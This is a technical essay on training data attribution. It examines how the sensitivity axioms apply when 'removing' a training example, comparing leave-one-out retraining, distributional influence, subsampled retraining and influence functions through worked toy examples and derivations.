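# What "removing" a training example means when the sensitivity axiom is applied to training data

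## What the sensitivity axiom says and what it needs to apply to training data

Training data attribution gives each example in a model's training set a score for its effect on a chosen output of the model. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf". The largest scores might go to a few dozen photographs of wolves in snow, or to one mislabelled husky. A positive score usually marks an example that pushed the model towards the output, and a negative score marks one that pushed it away. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) describes uses that range from choosing training data to tracing where a language model picked up a fact.

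Methods for computing such scores often disagree, even on the same model and dataset, and the correct scores are rarely available to check them against. One response is to set axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable score must meet. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) did this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for a related problem, feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and leaves the model unchanged. They chose axioms because it is hard to separate a method's mistakes from the model's own by experiment. Two of their axioms concern sensitivity.

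### The two axioms and the baseline

Sensitivity(a) applies to an input and a baseline, a second input used for comparison. If the two differ in exactly one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

Under Sensitivity(b), a variable must get a score of zero if the function that the network computes does not depend mathematically on it. This axiom already had the name "dummy" in the economics of cost sharing.

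The two sensitivity axioms differ too much in scope to combine into one rule that attribution is non-zero if a feature matters and zero if it doesn't. Sensitivity(a) compares two points, while Sensitivity(b) applies only when a condition holds over the whole domain. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) defines that condition as the output staying constant when only that variable changes, starting from any point in the domain.

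*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the gap between the axioms with a small example. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and take the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline $(1,0)$, only the second feature differs and the output rises from 0 to 1, so Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for $x_2$. Neither axiom constrains the score of $x_1$, because $x_1$ has the same value in the input and the baseline but $f$ depends on it. With the baseline $(0,0)$, both features differ and neither axiom constrains either score. Integrated gradients, the attribution method from the 2017 paper, gives the scores $(0,1)$ for the first baseline and $(1/2,1/2)$ for the second. Changing only the baseline therefore raises the first feature's share of the credit from zero to half.

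Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by appealing to how people assign blame. When people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. To represent absence, Sundararajan and colleagues propose an all-black picture for image networks and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that represent a word. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that dropping the baseline leads to contradictions when scores have to add up to a total. If a network returns the same number $c$ for every input, sensitivity requires every feature's score to be zero. But if the scores must sum to the output itself, instead of the output minus a baseline output, they must sum to $c$, which is impossible unless $c$ is zero.

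Choosing the baseline is a judgement call even for features. An "absent" feature might take a fixed reference value or the values that usually accompany the features still present, and Sarpong and Commey point out that these choices generally give different scores when features are correlated. But once someone has picked a baseline input, they only have to feed it to the trained network and read the output.

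### From features to training examples

*Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution to features, to training data and to internal components of a model, such as neurons or layers, is one problem. In its formulation, an attribution function scores elements for a given test output, and the three problems differ only in what the elements are. The paper supports this by showing that all three areas use the same techniques. For example, covering a patch of an image with a grey square to see how the prediction changes is the counterpart of leave-one-out (LOO) retraining, where one trains the model again without one example. The argument is convincing as a claim about shared techniques. To the objection that the three areas have separate histories, vocabularies and research communities, the paper replies that a common view would still help all of them.

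The sensitivity axioms raise a different problem, which is that the attribution function in this unified view takes elements and an output but specifies no baseline or removal operation. For features, we can add a baseline afterwards by running the network on another input. A training example has no separate place in the finished network that we could blank out, because its effect was combined with those of the other examples during training. To compare the model with one that lacks the example, we have to produce a second model. Zhang and colleagues describe one family of methods as removing or re-weighting training points and then retraining. This is a fair way to group the techniques, but it doesn't specify which operation defines the example's absence.

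Some notation helps here. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each of the $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, the number by which training measures the model's error on that example. A weight of zero means that the example is not in the training set. A learning algorithm turns the list of weights $w$ into a trained model, and a measurement turns the model into a single number. Let $F(w)$ be that number, the measured output. For linear regression with the loss on one test point as the measured output,

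$$\theta(w)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad F(w)=(\theta(w)^\top x_{\text{test}}-y_{\text{test}})^2 .$$

Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the full dataset, with every weight equal to one, and $\mathbf{1}_{-i}$ for the same list with a zero in place $i$. The axioms then carry over almost word for word:

- Sensitivity(a): if $F(\mathbf{1})\neq F(\mathbf{1}_{-i})$, example $i$ must get a non-zero score.
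- Sensitivity(b): if, for every choice of the other weights, $F$ stays constant as $w_i$ varies, example $i$ must get a score of zero.

So far, $F$ is undefined. Applying either axiom requires first specifying four things, each of which can reverse the conclusion about an example.

#### The measured output

An example can shift the model's loss on the husky photograph without changing the label "wolf", so it has an effect if $F$ is the loss but not if $F$ is the label. Less drastic differences in the choice of $F$ matter too. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on small pictures of clothing and ranked training examples by their exact effect on several measured outputs, holding everything else fixed. Ranking by the raw score of a class (its logit) gave a significantly different order from ranking by the loss. Ranking by a "soft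 margin", one of their alternatives, gave exactly the same order as the loss, because each is a strictly monotonic function of the other.

#### The meaning of a weight of zero

"Not in the training set" sounds unambiguous, and in the regression formula above it is. Now add a penalty on large parameters, as practitioners commonly do, and average the losses instead of summing them. Suppose the model predicts $\theta x$ and has two training examples, $(x,y)=(1,3)$ and $(0,5)$. The second can teach the model nothing about $\theta$, since the prediction at $x=0$ is zero whatever $\theta$ is. Training minimises

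$$\tfrac12\left[(\theta-3)^2+(0-5)^2\right]+\tfrac12\theta^2,$$

which gives $\theta=1.5$. Delete the second example and keep the factor $\tfrac12$ in front of the remaining loss, and $\theta$ stays at 1.5. Delete it and average over the one example that remains, and the loss counts for more against the penalty, so $\theta$ moves to 2. An example with no information in it has an effect under one reading of "weight zero" and none under the other. Deng and colleagues keep the original divisor in their derivation, so that deletion amounts to changing the example's weight by $-1/n$, but someone who simply runs the training code on a shorter dataset may well get the other version.

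#### The training procedure

Neural network training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. If $F(\mathbf{1})$ and $F(\mathbf{1}_{-i})$ come from separate runs with fresh randomness, they will nearly always differ, and Sensitivity(a) would then require a non-zero score for practically every example. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish two ways to avoid this. One is to average over many runs, which is suited to questions about the learning algorithm. The other is to fix the starting parameters and the data order, which makes $F$ deterministic and is suited to questions about one particular model.

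*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling attribution methods to larger models, includes a leave-one-out check that shows how much must be held constant when an example is removed. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one chosen example, for 2,550 runs in all. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters, the order of the data and its division into batches of eight. When an example was removed, its batch shrank to seven and the later batches stayed the same. If later examples had moved up to fill the gap, removing one example would also have changed which examples many others shared a batch with.

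Sometimes only the finished model is available, so the training can't be rerun. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes continuing training from the finished model twice, once on the full data and once without the example, and comparing the results. This is a legitimate $F$, but it differs from the one defined by rerunning the training, because the example has already influenced the finished model.

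#### Whether the other examples stay in place

Sensitivity(a) applies only when the input and baseline differ in a single unit. For a training example $i$, the baseline must therefore be the full dataset without $i$, so each example needs its own baseline. If the empty dataset were the common baseline, by analogy with the black image, the axiom would apply only to training sets of size one. If whole groups are removed at once, the axiom applies to groups. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, compares a model trained on everything with one trained without a whole group, such as an artistic style. An effect of the group doesn't establish that any single picture in it has an effect.

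### Zero-effect examples and null players

The gap between the two axioms can be described with two definitions. An example is a zero-effect example if removing it from the full dataset, under a stated procedure, leaves the measured output unchanged. It is a null player if adding it to any subset of the data leaves the output unchanged. The dummy axiom of cooperative game theory, which Sarpong and Commey set out next to Sensitivity(b), uses the second condition, with coalitions of players in place of subsets of examples. Sensitivity(b) in the form given above is slightly more demanding because it also covers fractional weights.

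A model that predicts a single number, the weighted mean of its training targets, shows the difference between the two notions. If the targets are 1, 2 and 3, the prediction is 2. Removing the second example leaves it at $(1+3)/2=2$, and giving that example any other weight also has no effect as long as the other two are present with weight one. Without the third example, however, the first two give a prediction of 1.5, and the first alone gives 1. The second example matters there, so it is not a null player, and Sensitivity(b) does not require its score to be zero. Sensitivity(a) does not require a non-zero score either.

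The uninformative example at $x=0$ is a true null player as long as the divisor stays fixed, because adding it doesn't change $\theta$, whether or not the other example is in the data.

Training examples that have zero effect when deleted but are not null players are easy to produce. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) fit a curve to a set of points, and the curve passes exactly through a training point A. Deleting A and refitting gives the same curve, so A gets no credit for the prediction at a test point right beside it. They call this counterintuitive, because A and its two neighbours jointly determine the curve there. In their terms, deleting A removes only the information that A alone supplies and keeps whatever it shares with its neighbours.

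The zero is correct under leave-one-out removal. Yang and colleagues object to that baseline and propose another, which keeps all the inputs and changes the targets. In the three-number example, replacing the middle target with 0 instead of deleting the example lowers the prediction from 2 to 4/3, so the example's attribution is no longer zero. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. If the target is replaced with the model's own prediction, which is 2, the prediction doesn't change. Yang and colleagues show that the influence function, a standard attribution method based on derivatives, implicitly uses this last replacement when the loss is the squared error.

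Loose use of "dummy" obscures the difference between a null player, which has no effect when added to any subset of the other examples, and an example whose deletion from the full training set changes nothing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe their axiom as giving a zero score whenever an input "has no effect on the function", which is correct if "the function" means the whole function. But a reader who deletes one example and sees no change could easily think the description covers that case too. Checking for a null player also takes far more work. With twenty other examples, it means testing 1,048,576 subsets, while a zero-effect check needs only one.

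### Four removal counterfactuals

A removal counterfactual is a full specification of how the altered model comes about when an example goes or loses weight. Four of them dominate the literature:

1. Retraining: train the model again without the example and compare the two models.
2. Infinitesimal reweighting: compute how fast the output changes as the example's weight moves slightly away from its present value, and use that rate as the influence function.
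3. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF): find the parameters that best undo the example's loss while staying close to the finished model's predictions and parameters.
4. Unlearning by fine-tuning: take further training steps from the finished model whose purpose is to cancel the example's effect.

Researchers often treat operations that need less compute than retraining as approximations to it, as *GUDA* does with unlearning. Li and colleagues give good reason to doubt that these operations all estimate a single fact about whether an example matters and disagree only because of estimation error. Their clothing classifier has a single best set of parameters, so they could compute the altered models accurately and keep approximation error out of the comparison. Exact removal and exact upweighting still ranked the training examples differently, and the rankings diverged as the size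 of the weight change varied. The ranking from infinitesimal reweighting was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step on the example. The classifier was deliberately simple, but they report the same qualitative pattern for a small neural network, where the best parameters are no longer unique and "train the model again" needs further specification.

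## Removal by retraining without the example

The most literal way to take an example away is LOO retraining: train on all the data, train again without the example, and subtract the first measured output from the second. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, define the LOO score of example $i$ as

$$\tau_i=f\big(\theta^\star(\mathcal D\setminus\{z_i\})\big)-f\big(\theta^\star(\mathcal D)\big),$$

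where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $z_i$ is the example, $f$ is the measurement and $\theta^\star$ stands for the parameters that minimise the average training loss. In the earlier notation this is $F(\mathbf 1_{-i})-F(\mathbf 1)$.

The formula assumes that a single best set of parameters exists and that training finds it, so the result doesn't depend on how training proceeds. Both assumptions generally fail for neural networks. Bae and colleagues therefore also write the trained parameters as $\theta^s(\mathcal D;\lambda,\xi)$, where $\lambda$ holds the settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and $\xi$ holds the random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Deleting an example changes $\mathcal D$ but doesn't determine which $\lambda$ and $\xi$ to use when retraining.

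### The choices inside "train again"

A model with one parameter is enough to show how much these choices matter. Suppose it predicts $\theta$ for every input, and each training step moves $\theta$ halfway towards the target of the current example. Examples A, B and C have the targets 8, 4 and 0. Starting from $\theta=0$ and visiting A, B and C in that order, $\theta$ goes to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 2. Now remove B:

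| How the runs go | Output with B | Output without B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0, order A, B, C; skip B's step | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Same, but keep three steps by visiting A again at the end | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Start at 0, order B, A, C; skip B's step | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Start at 8, order A, B, C; skip B's step | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Continue from the finished model ($\theta=2$), with and without B | 2.25 | 2.5 | +0.25 |

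B is a zero-effect example only in the first row, because $\theta$ is already 4 when training reaches B. Each row defines a different $F(w)$, and each kind of choice has a precedent in practice.

If the removed example's slot is left empty, someone also has to choose the divisor, because training usually averages over a batch of several examples. In the update rule that Bae and colleagues use, the removed example's gradient gets a weight of zero and the divisor stays at the original batch size. A training loop that averages over whatever is present would instead give the seven remaining examples in a batch of eight a weight of 1/7 each. *LoRIF* treats the slot in two ways. Its leave-one-out check leaves the slot empty, as described earlier. A second experiment, which deletes whole groups from 232,585 blocks of text, filters them out of the shuffled list, so later blocks move up into earlier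 batches. Filtering is a fair way to compare two attribution methods if both are tested with it, but it is a different kind of removal from leaving the slot empty.

Removing examples can change the number of training steps or how often each remaining example is used. The group experiment kept three passes through the data, with batches of eight, so deleting a quarter of the blocks cut training from about 87,000 steps to about 65,000. *LoRIF* warns that the changes it reports from the full-data model therefore include the effect of shorter training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) kept the number of steps fixed however much data they removed, so the remaining examples were used more often. Even deleting one example can shorten training. With batches of eight, 1,024 examples fill 128 batches but 1,023 fill only 127, so a data loader set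 to drop incomplete batches will also skip the seven left over on every pass.

Retraining can use a cold start, from the original initialisation, or a warm start, from the finished model. Bae and colleagues recount that some early tests of influence functions used a warm start without the example and compared the result with the finished model. If training had not converged, part of the difference comes from the additional steps. In the toy model, continuing without B takes the output from 2 to 2.5, but continuing with all three examples takes it to 2.25. Comparing the two continuations, as in the last row of the table, subtracts the change due to the additional steps alone.

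### Training noise and tolerance

In the toy model, changing only the starting point moves the output from 2 to 3, a larger change than two of the non-zero effects in the table. For real networks, Bae and colleagues cite earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the noise from retraining often obscured the effect of deleting one example.

Fixing all the randomness, one of the two remedies that Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish, takes some care. For its leave-one-out runs, *LoRIF* disabled dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and a reduced-precision number format, and enabled deterministic algorithms. With everything fixed, an exact zero becomes possible when the deleted example contributes no gradient at any of its visits, as B does in the first row. Almost any other example changes the parameters slightly, and later steps can magnify the change. In a revised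 version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that training can be chaotic enough for a tiny change in the data to lead a run with the same seed to a different region of parameter space. So Sensitivity(a) rules out a zero score for nearly every example even with a fixed seed.

The other remedy, averaging, leads to expected LOO, which Bae and colleagues describe as the more standardised version for neural networks. It compares means over the random choices:

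$$\mathbb E_\xi\big[f(\theta^s(\mathcal D\setminus\{z_i\};\lambda,\xi))\big]-\mathbb E_\xi\big[f(\theta^s(\mathcal D;\lambda,\xi))\big].$$

This quantity can be exactly zero, but experimenters can't observe that it is, because they can only average over finitely many runs. That average will be slightly off zero even when the true difference is zero.

A usable definition of "no effect" needs a tolerance $\delta$, the smallest change in the measured output that matters for the purpose at hand. An example has no effect, to within $\delta$, if the confidence interval for its average effect lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. An interval that contains zero but extends outside that range is inconclusive. If the change between paired runs has a standard deviation of $s$, then $R$ pairs give a 95% interval of roughly $\pm 2s/\sqrt R$. With $s=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, testing one example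 takes at least 400 pairs of runs, and halving the tolerance quadruples that number. Sharing seeds within a pair reduces $s$ as long as the two runs stay close together.

Averaging over hundreds of runs can be enough to detect the effect of deleting one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network on a standard dataset to predict a property of concrete, then retrained it with single examples deleted. Individual runs gave almost the same outputs whichever example was missing. But as the number of seeds per deletion rose into the hundreds, the correlation between the predicted and actual average outputs approached 90%, even though the full-data and retrained models did not share seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but not broken. That seems right for this network, although a high correlation across deletions doesn't prove that any particular example has an effect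 of zero.

### The distribution of outputs

Averaging treats the spread between runs as a nuisance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it is part of what the data determine. In their framework, which they call distributional training data attribution, a training run draws one model from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. Let $P$ be the distribution of the measured output over runs on the full data, and $P_{-i}$ the distribution without example $i$. The distributional influence of the example is $\Delta(P,P_{-i})$, where $\Delta$ is some measure of difference. They suggest three:

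- *Mean influence* is the mean of $P$ minus the mean of $P_{-i}$, so it matches expected LOO up to its sign.
- *Variance influence* is the variance of $P_{-i}$ minus the variance of $P$.
- *Wasserstein influence* is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one must move the outputs in $P$ to turn it into $P_{-i}$. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

These measures can pick out different examples. In a curve-fitting task with one input variable, removing the point $x_{30}$ shifted the mean output at a test input the most. Its neighbour $x_{31}$ had the largest Wasserstein influence, and removing it shifted the mean modestly but made the outputs much more spread out. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to look for training images whose removal would reduce the variance while barely moving the mean. Retraining without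 those images confirmed the prediction.

To see how much the rankings differ in general, they retrained on 20 random subsets that each left out 10% of the data, with 50 seeds per subset. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% for the concrete network and 54% for MNIST. The top tenths by mean and by variance overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Some of this disagreement is probably estimation error, because a variance estimated from 50 runs is accurate only to within about 20%. They also removed examples in groups, so the results don't show how common variance-only effects are among single examples.

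Whether an example that changes only the variance has zero effect depends on $F$. Suppose that every run on the full data outputs 2, while runs without the example output 1 or 3 with equal probability. The mean is 2 in both cases, so the example has zero effect under expected LOO, and Sensitivity(a) requires nothing. Yet for every seed, removing the example changes the output by 1. If the measured output is instead the squared error against a test target of 2, removing the example also changes the mean, from 0 to 1. An example that changes only the variance of one measured output may therefore change the mean of another.

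The reverse can happen too. Suppose half the seeds produce an output of 1 and half produce 3, and deleting the example swaps which seeds give which. The distributions with and without the example are identical, so all three influences are zero, yet every individual model's output has changed by 2. A zero Wasserstein influence is the strictest zero available for the training procedure as a whole, but it doesn't imply that any particular model's output is unaffected by the example.

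#### Influence functions without convexity

Few people can afford hundreds of retrainings per example, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues also want to predict $P_{-i}$ from runs on the full data. They start from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates an entire training run with respect to an example's weight. Give example $k$ the weight $1-\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=1$ removes it, and let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$, taken at $\varepsilon=0$. For training by stochastic gradient descent with batches of size $B$,

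$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_{k,t}\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's average loss, $\ell_k$ is the example's loss, and $\delta_{k,t}$ is 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The second term adds a contribution each time the example is in the batch. The first term carries earlier contributions forward and, when the steps are small, shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upwards.

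Now let the parameters settle at a local minimum $\theta^\star$ of the average loss over all $N$ examples, with curvature $H$. The example turns up in a fraction $B/N$ of the batches, so the average push is $\eta_t\nabla\ell_k/N$, and $r$ stops drifting when $Hr=\nabla\ell_k/N$. This gives

$$r_\infty=\frac1N H^{+}\nabla\ell_k(\theta^\star),$$

where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $H$ in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. Up to the factor $1/N$, this is the influence function. The classical derivation obtains it by assuming a unique optimum, which a strictly convex loss guarantees. The limit argument needs neither.

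The theorem requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that training approach its local minima fast enough, that the non-zero curvatures stay away from zero, and that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions. If the run ends at a saddle point, $r_t$ diverges. Even when these conditions hold, the limit is exact only up to a component in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. On the concrete data, that component hardly affected the measured output, and the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training. A second theorem derives the same formula from a model in which trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, which favours low losses. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, the influence function becomes the best small shift for turning the original distribution into the one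 with the example slightly downweighted.

In practice, one trains several models on the full data, shifts each by $r_\infty$, and treats the results as approximate samples from the retrained distribution. Each shift stays around the model's own minimum, so it can't represent a run that would have reached a different minimum without the example. This limitation may matter particularly for variance. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues scored methods on predicting changes in variance across random subsets, every method except unrolled differentiation fell short, including influence functions, despite the successful hand-picked cases on MNIST.

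### Redundancy and subsampled retraining

Deleting an example doesn't remove what it shares with the others, as Yang and colleagues' curve illustrated, and using more seeds doesn't help with this. If a dataset has six nearly identical photographs of one dog and one is deleted, the model can learn much the same thing from the other five. Exact duplicates are the limiting case. All six photographs may have LOO effects close to zero even if deleting them together would change the prediction.

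Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate how much this matters in real image collections. They score how strongly a training image is memorised by how much more often models label it correctly when it is in their training data than when it is not. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had an estimated score of 0.3 or more. Images with low scores looked much more typical of their class, which fits the idea that the rest of the data can stand in for them.

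They also looked for pairs in which one training image had a marked effect on one test image of the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and change the probability of a correct label on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs, covering 2.92% of the test set. The classifier learned to label the other 97% of test images from the training set too, but no single training image met both thresholds for any of them. Single training images may well have had smaller effects on these test images. Removing a random 32% of the training images lowered test accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, a drop that a search for strong individual effects would largely miss.

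Feldman and Zhang did not obtain these numbers by deleting images one at a time. Estimating every example's effect directly to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about five million training runs for a dataset of 50,000. They trained on random subsets instead and compared the models whose subset included an image with the models whose subset did not. The quantity they were after is

$$\mathrm{infl}_m(i)=\mathbb E_I\big[F(I\cup\{i\})-F(I)\big],$$

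where $I$ is a random set of $m-1$ other examples and $F$ averages over the training randomness. One pool of models serves all the examples at once, so 2,000 runs were enough for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. Each subset held 70% of the data.

Subsampling can detect the influence of some redundant examples because their substitutes are sometimes missing. If each random subset contains 70% of the data, a single near-copy is absent from about 30% of the subsets. Five near-copies are all absent from only about 0.24% of them, so subsampling still misses the influence of a heavily repeated example. With subsets of half the data, all five are absent about 3% of the time. Feldman and Zhang connect the half-size version to the Shapley value from game theory, but the average over uniformly random subsets that they describe is strictly the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives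 every subset size equal weight.

The subsampled score measures something different from LOO, and it can be zero because an example's effects in different subsets cancel. In the earlier model that predicts the mean of the targets 1, 2 and 3, adding the middle example raises the prediction by 0.5 if only the first is present and lowers it by 0.5 if only the third is, so its average effect over subsets of size two is zero.

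Researchers now retrain models on random subsets mainly to evaluate attribution methods. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the summed attribution scores of the examples in each subset and the average output of models trained on that subset. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, retrained 5 to 100 times on each, and found that linear datamodeling scores fell significantly when each subset left out only one example.

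Noise remains a problem even with larger removals. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) defines $\lambda$ as the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Its median was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a text classifier and 0.39 for a language model. When $R$ seeds are averaged per subset, the remaining noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. With the common choice of five seeds, a perfect attribution method would score about 0.77 on the image classifier and 0.98 on the text classifier, so a tolerance that suits one model may not work for another.

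Vary and colleagues estimate the noise variance from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the five-seed grades with two to five times fewer retrainings. The correction makes a correlation taken over many subsets more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the noise in the estimate for any single example.

### The claim that retraining is what removal means

There is a good argument for preferring retraining to operations that need less compute. An attribution score is meant to measure what an example contributed to a model, and the example made its contribution during training, so the direct check is to train without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents the effect of altering or removing an example as a principled way to trace predictions back to data. On that account, LOO retraining measures the effect of removal directly, and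 influence functions are used because retraining takes too much compute. The argument is strong against operations that start from the finished model, since that model has already been shaped by the example.

Retraining without the example is weaker as a way of choosing one $F$. The obvious candidate, the run that would have happened if nobody had collected the example, also changes the treatment of nearly every other example, because shuffling 1,023 examples generally gives a quite different order from shuffling 1,024 with the same seed. *LoRIF*'s version leaves an empty slot and isolates the example much better, but no developer would have trained that way by default. Asking what the example contributed doesn't determine which run to use, so someone has to choose between realism and control.

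Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer the distributional version to a fixed seed, partly because influence functions predict the distribution more accurately and do better on downstream tasks when used that way. This is a sensible reason for someone who wants a quantity that computationally feasible methods can estimate, but it matters less to someone asking whether one photograph changed the particular model a company released. When deletion swaps the outputs of different seeds, the distribution stays the same, so under the distributional version the photograph had no effect, which would be wrong for that model.

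## Infinitesimal change of an example's weight

Retraining compares the measured output when an example has weight one with the output when it has weight zero. The influence function is the derivative of that output with respect to the example's weight, taken at weight one. Multiplying this derivative by the change in weight from one to zero estimates the effect of deletion, but the estimate is reliable only if the derivative stays roughly constant over that range. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

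### Deriving the formula

Let $\ell_j(\theta)$ be the loss on example $j$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, with any penalty on large parameters folded in. Training on $n$ examples minimises the average loss $J(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_j\ell_j(\theta)$, and $\hat\theta$ is the minimiser. Now add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of example $i$'s loss:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\,\big[J(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)\big].$$

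This gives the example the weight $w_i=1+n\varepsilon$ and keeps the divisor at $n$, so $\varepsilon=-1/n$ deletes it. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. With $\nabla$ for the gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters,

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Let $H=\nabla^2J(\hat\theta)$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the optimum. If $H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that the equation defines a smooth curve $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ near $\varepsilon=0$. Differentiating the equation along that curve and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)=0$, and therefore

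$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The gradient measures the example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss on the other examples has little curvature.

Let $f(\theta)$ be the measured output as a function of the parameters. By the chain rule, its derivative is

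$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the first-order estimate of deletion:

$$F(\mathbf 1_{-i})-F(\mathbf 1)\approx\frac1n\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

We can check the formula on the model that predicts the mean of the targets 1, 2 and 3, using half the squared error as the loss. The optimum is 2, the Hessian is 1, and the first example's gradient is $2-1=1$, so the formula gives a predicted rise of 1/3 when that example is deleted. The actual rise is 1/2. For the second example, the gradient, the estimated change and the true change are all zero.

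The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss, parameters exactly at the minimum, and an invertible Hessian. Connecting the result with retraining also requires a unique optimum, which neural networks generally lack.

Koh and Liang derive that if training stops slightly short of the minimum, one Newton step (a jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) changes the parameters by roughly the influence term plus a constant that is the same for every example. Incomplete training can therefore leave the differences between examples intact. If the Hessian is not invertible, the usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to its diagonal. Damping also changes the counterfactual, as the next section explains.

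### Where the derivative agrees with deletion

In least squares, we can compare the first-order estimate of the change in the parameters with the exact change. Suppose the model predicts $x^\top\theta$ and its loss is half the squared error. Let $S=\sum_jx_jx_j^\top$, and let $e_i=x_i^\top\hat\theta-y_i$ be the error on example $i$. Then $H=S/n$ and $\nabla\ell_i=e_ix_i$, so the estimate is $S^{-1}x_ie_i$.

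Deleting the example leaves a quadratic loss with curvature $S-x_ix_i^\top$. All the gradients summed to zero at $\hat\theta$, so the remaining ones sum to $-e_ix_i$. One Newton step reaches the minimum of a quadratic exactly, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting a matrix after such a subtraction gives

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=(S-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_ie_i=\frac{S^{-1}x_ie_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^\top S^{-1}x_i.$$

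The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage. If the example's target goes up by one, the model's prediction for that example goes up by $h_i$. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples in the dataset add up to the number of parameters. In the three-number model, each example has a leverage of 1/3, and dividing the estimate of 1/3 by $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$ gives the true change of 1/2.

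The change in the prediction at a test input $x_{\text{test}}$ is $x_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}x_ie_i/(1-h_i)$. As long as $h_i<1$, this is zero exactly when the first-order estimate is zero, which happens when the model fits the example exactly or when $x_{\text{test}}^\top S^{-1}x_i=0$. The influence function therefore satisfies Sensitivity(a) relative to deletion here, even though it gets the size of the change wrong. This error can change how examples rank, because two examples with the same influence score but leverages of 0.1 and 0.9 differ ninefold in their deletion effects.

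Influence scores and deletion agree about which examples have zero effect only if the measured output is a prediction. Suppose the output is instead the squared error on a test target of 2, which the three-number model predicts exactly. The error is at its minimum, so $\nabla f$ is zero and every training example gets an influence score of zero. But deleting the first example moves the prediction to 2.5 and raises the error to 0.25. The score therefore violates Sensitivity(a), even though every assumption of the derivation holds.

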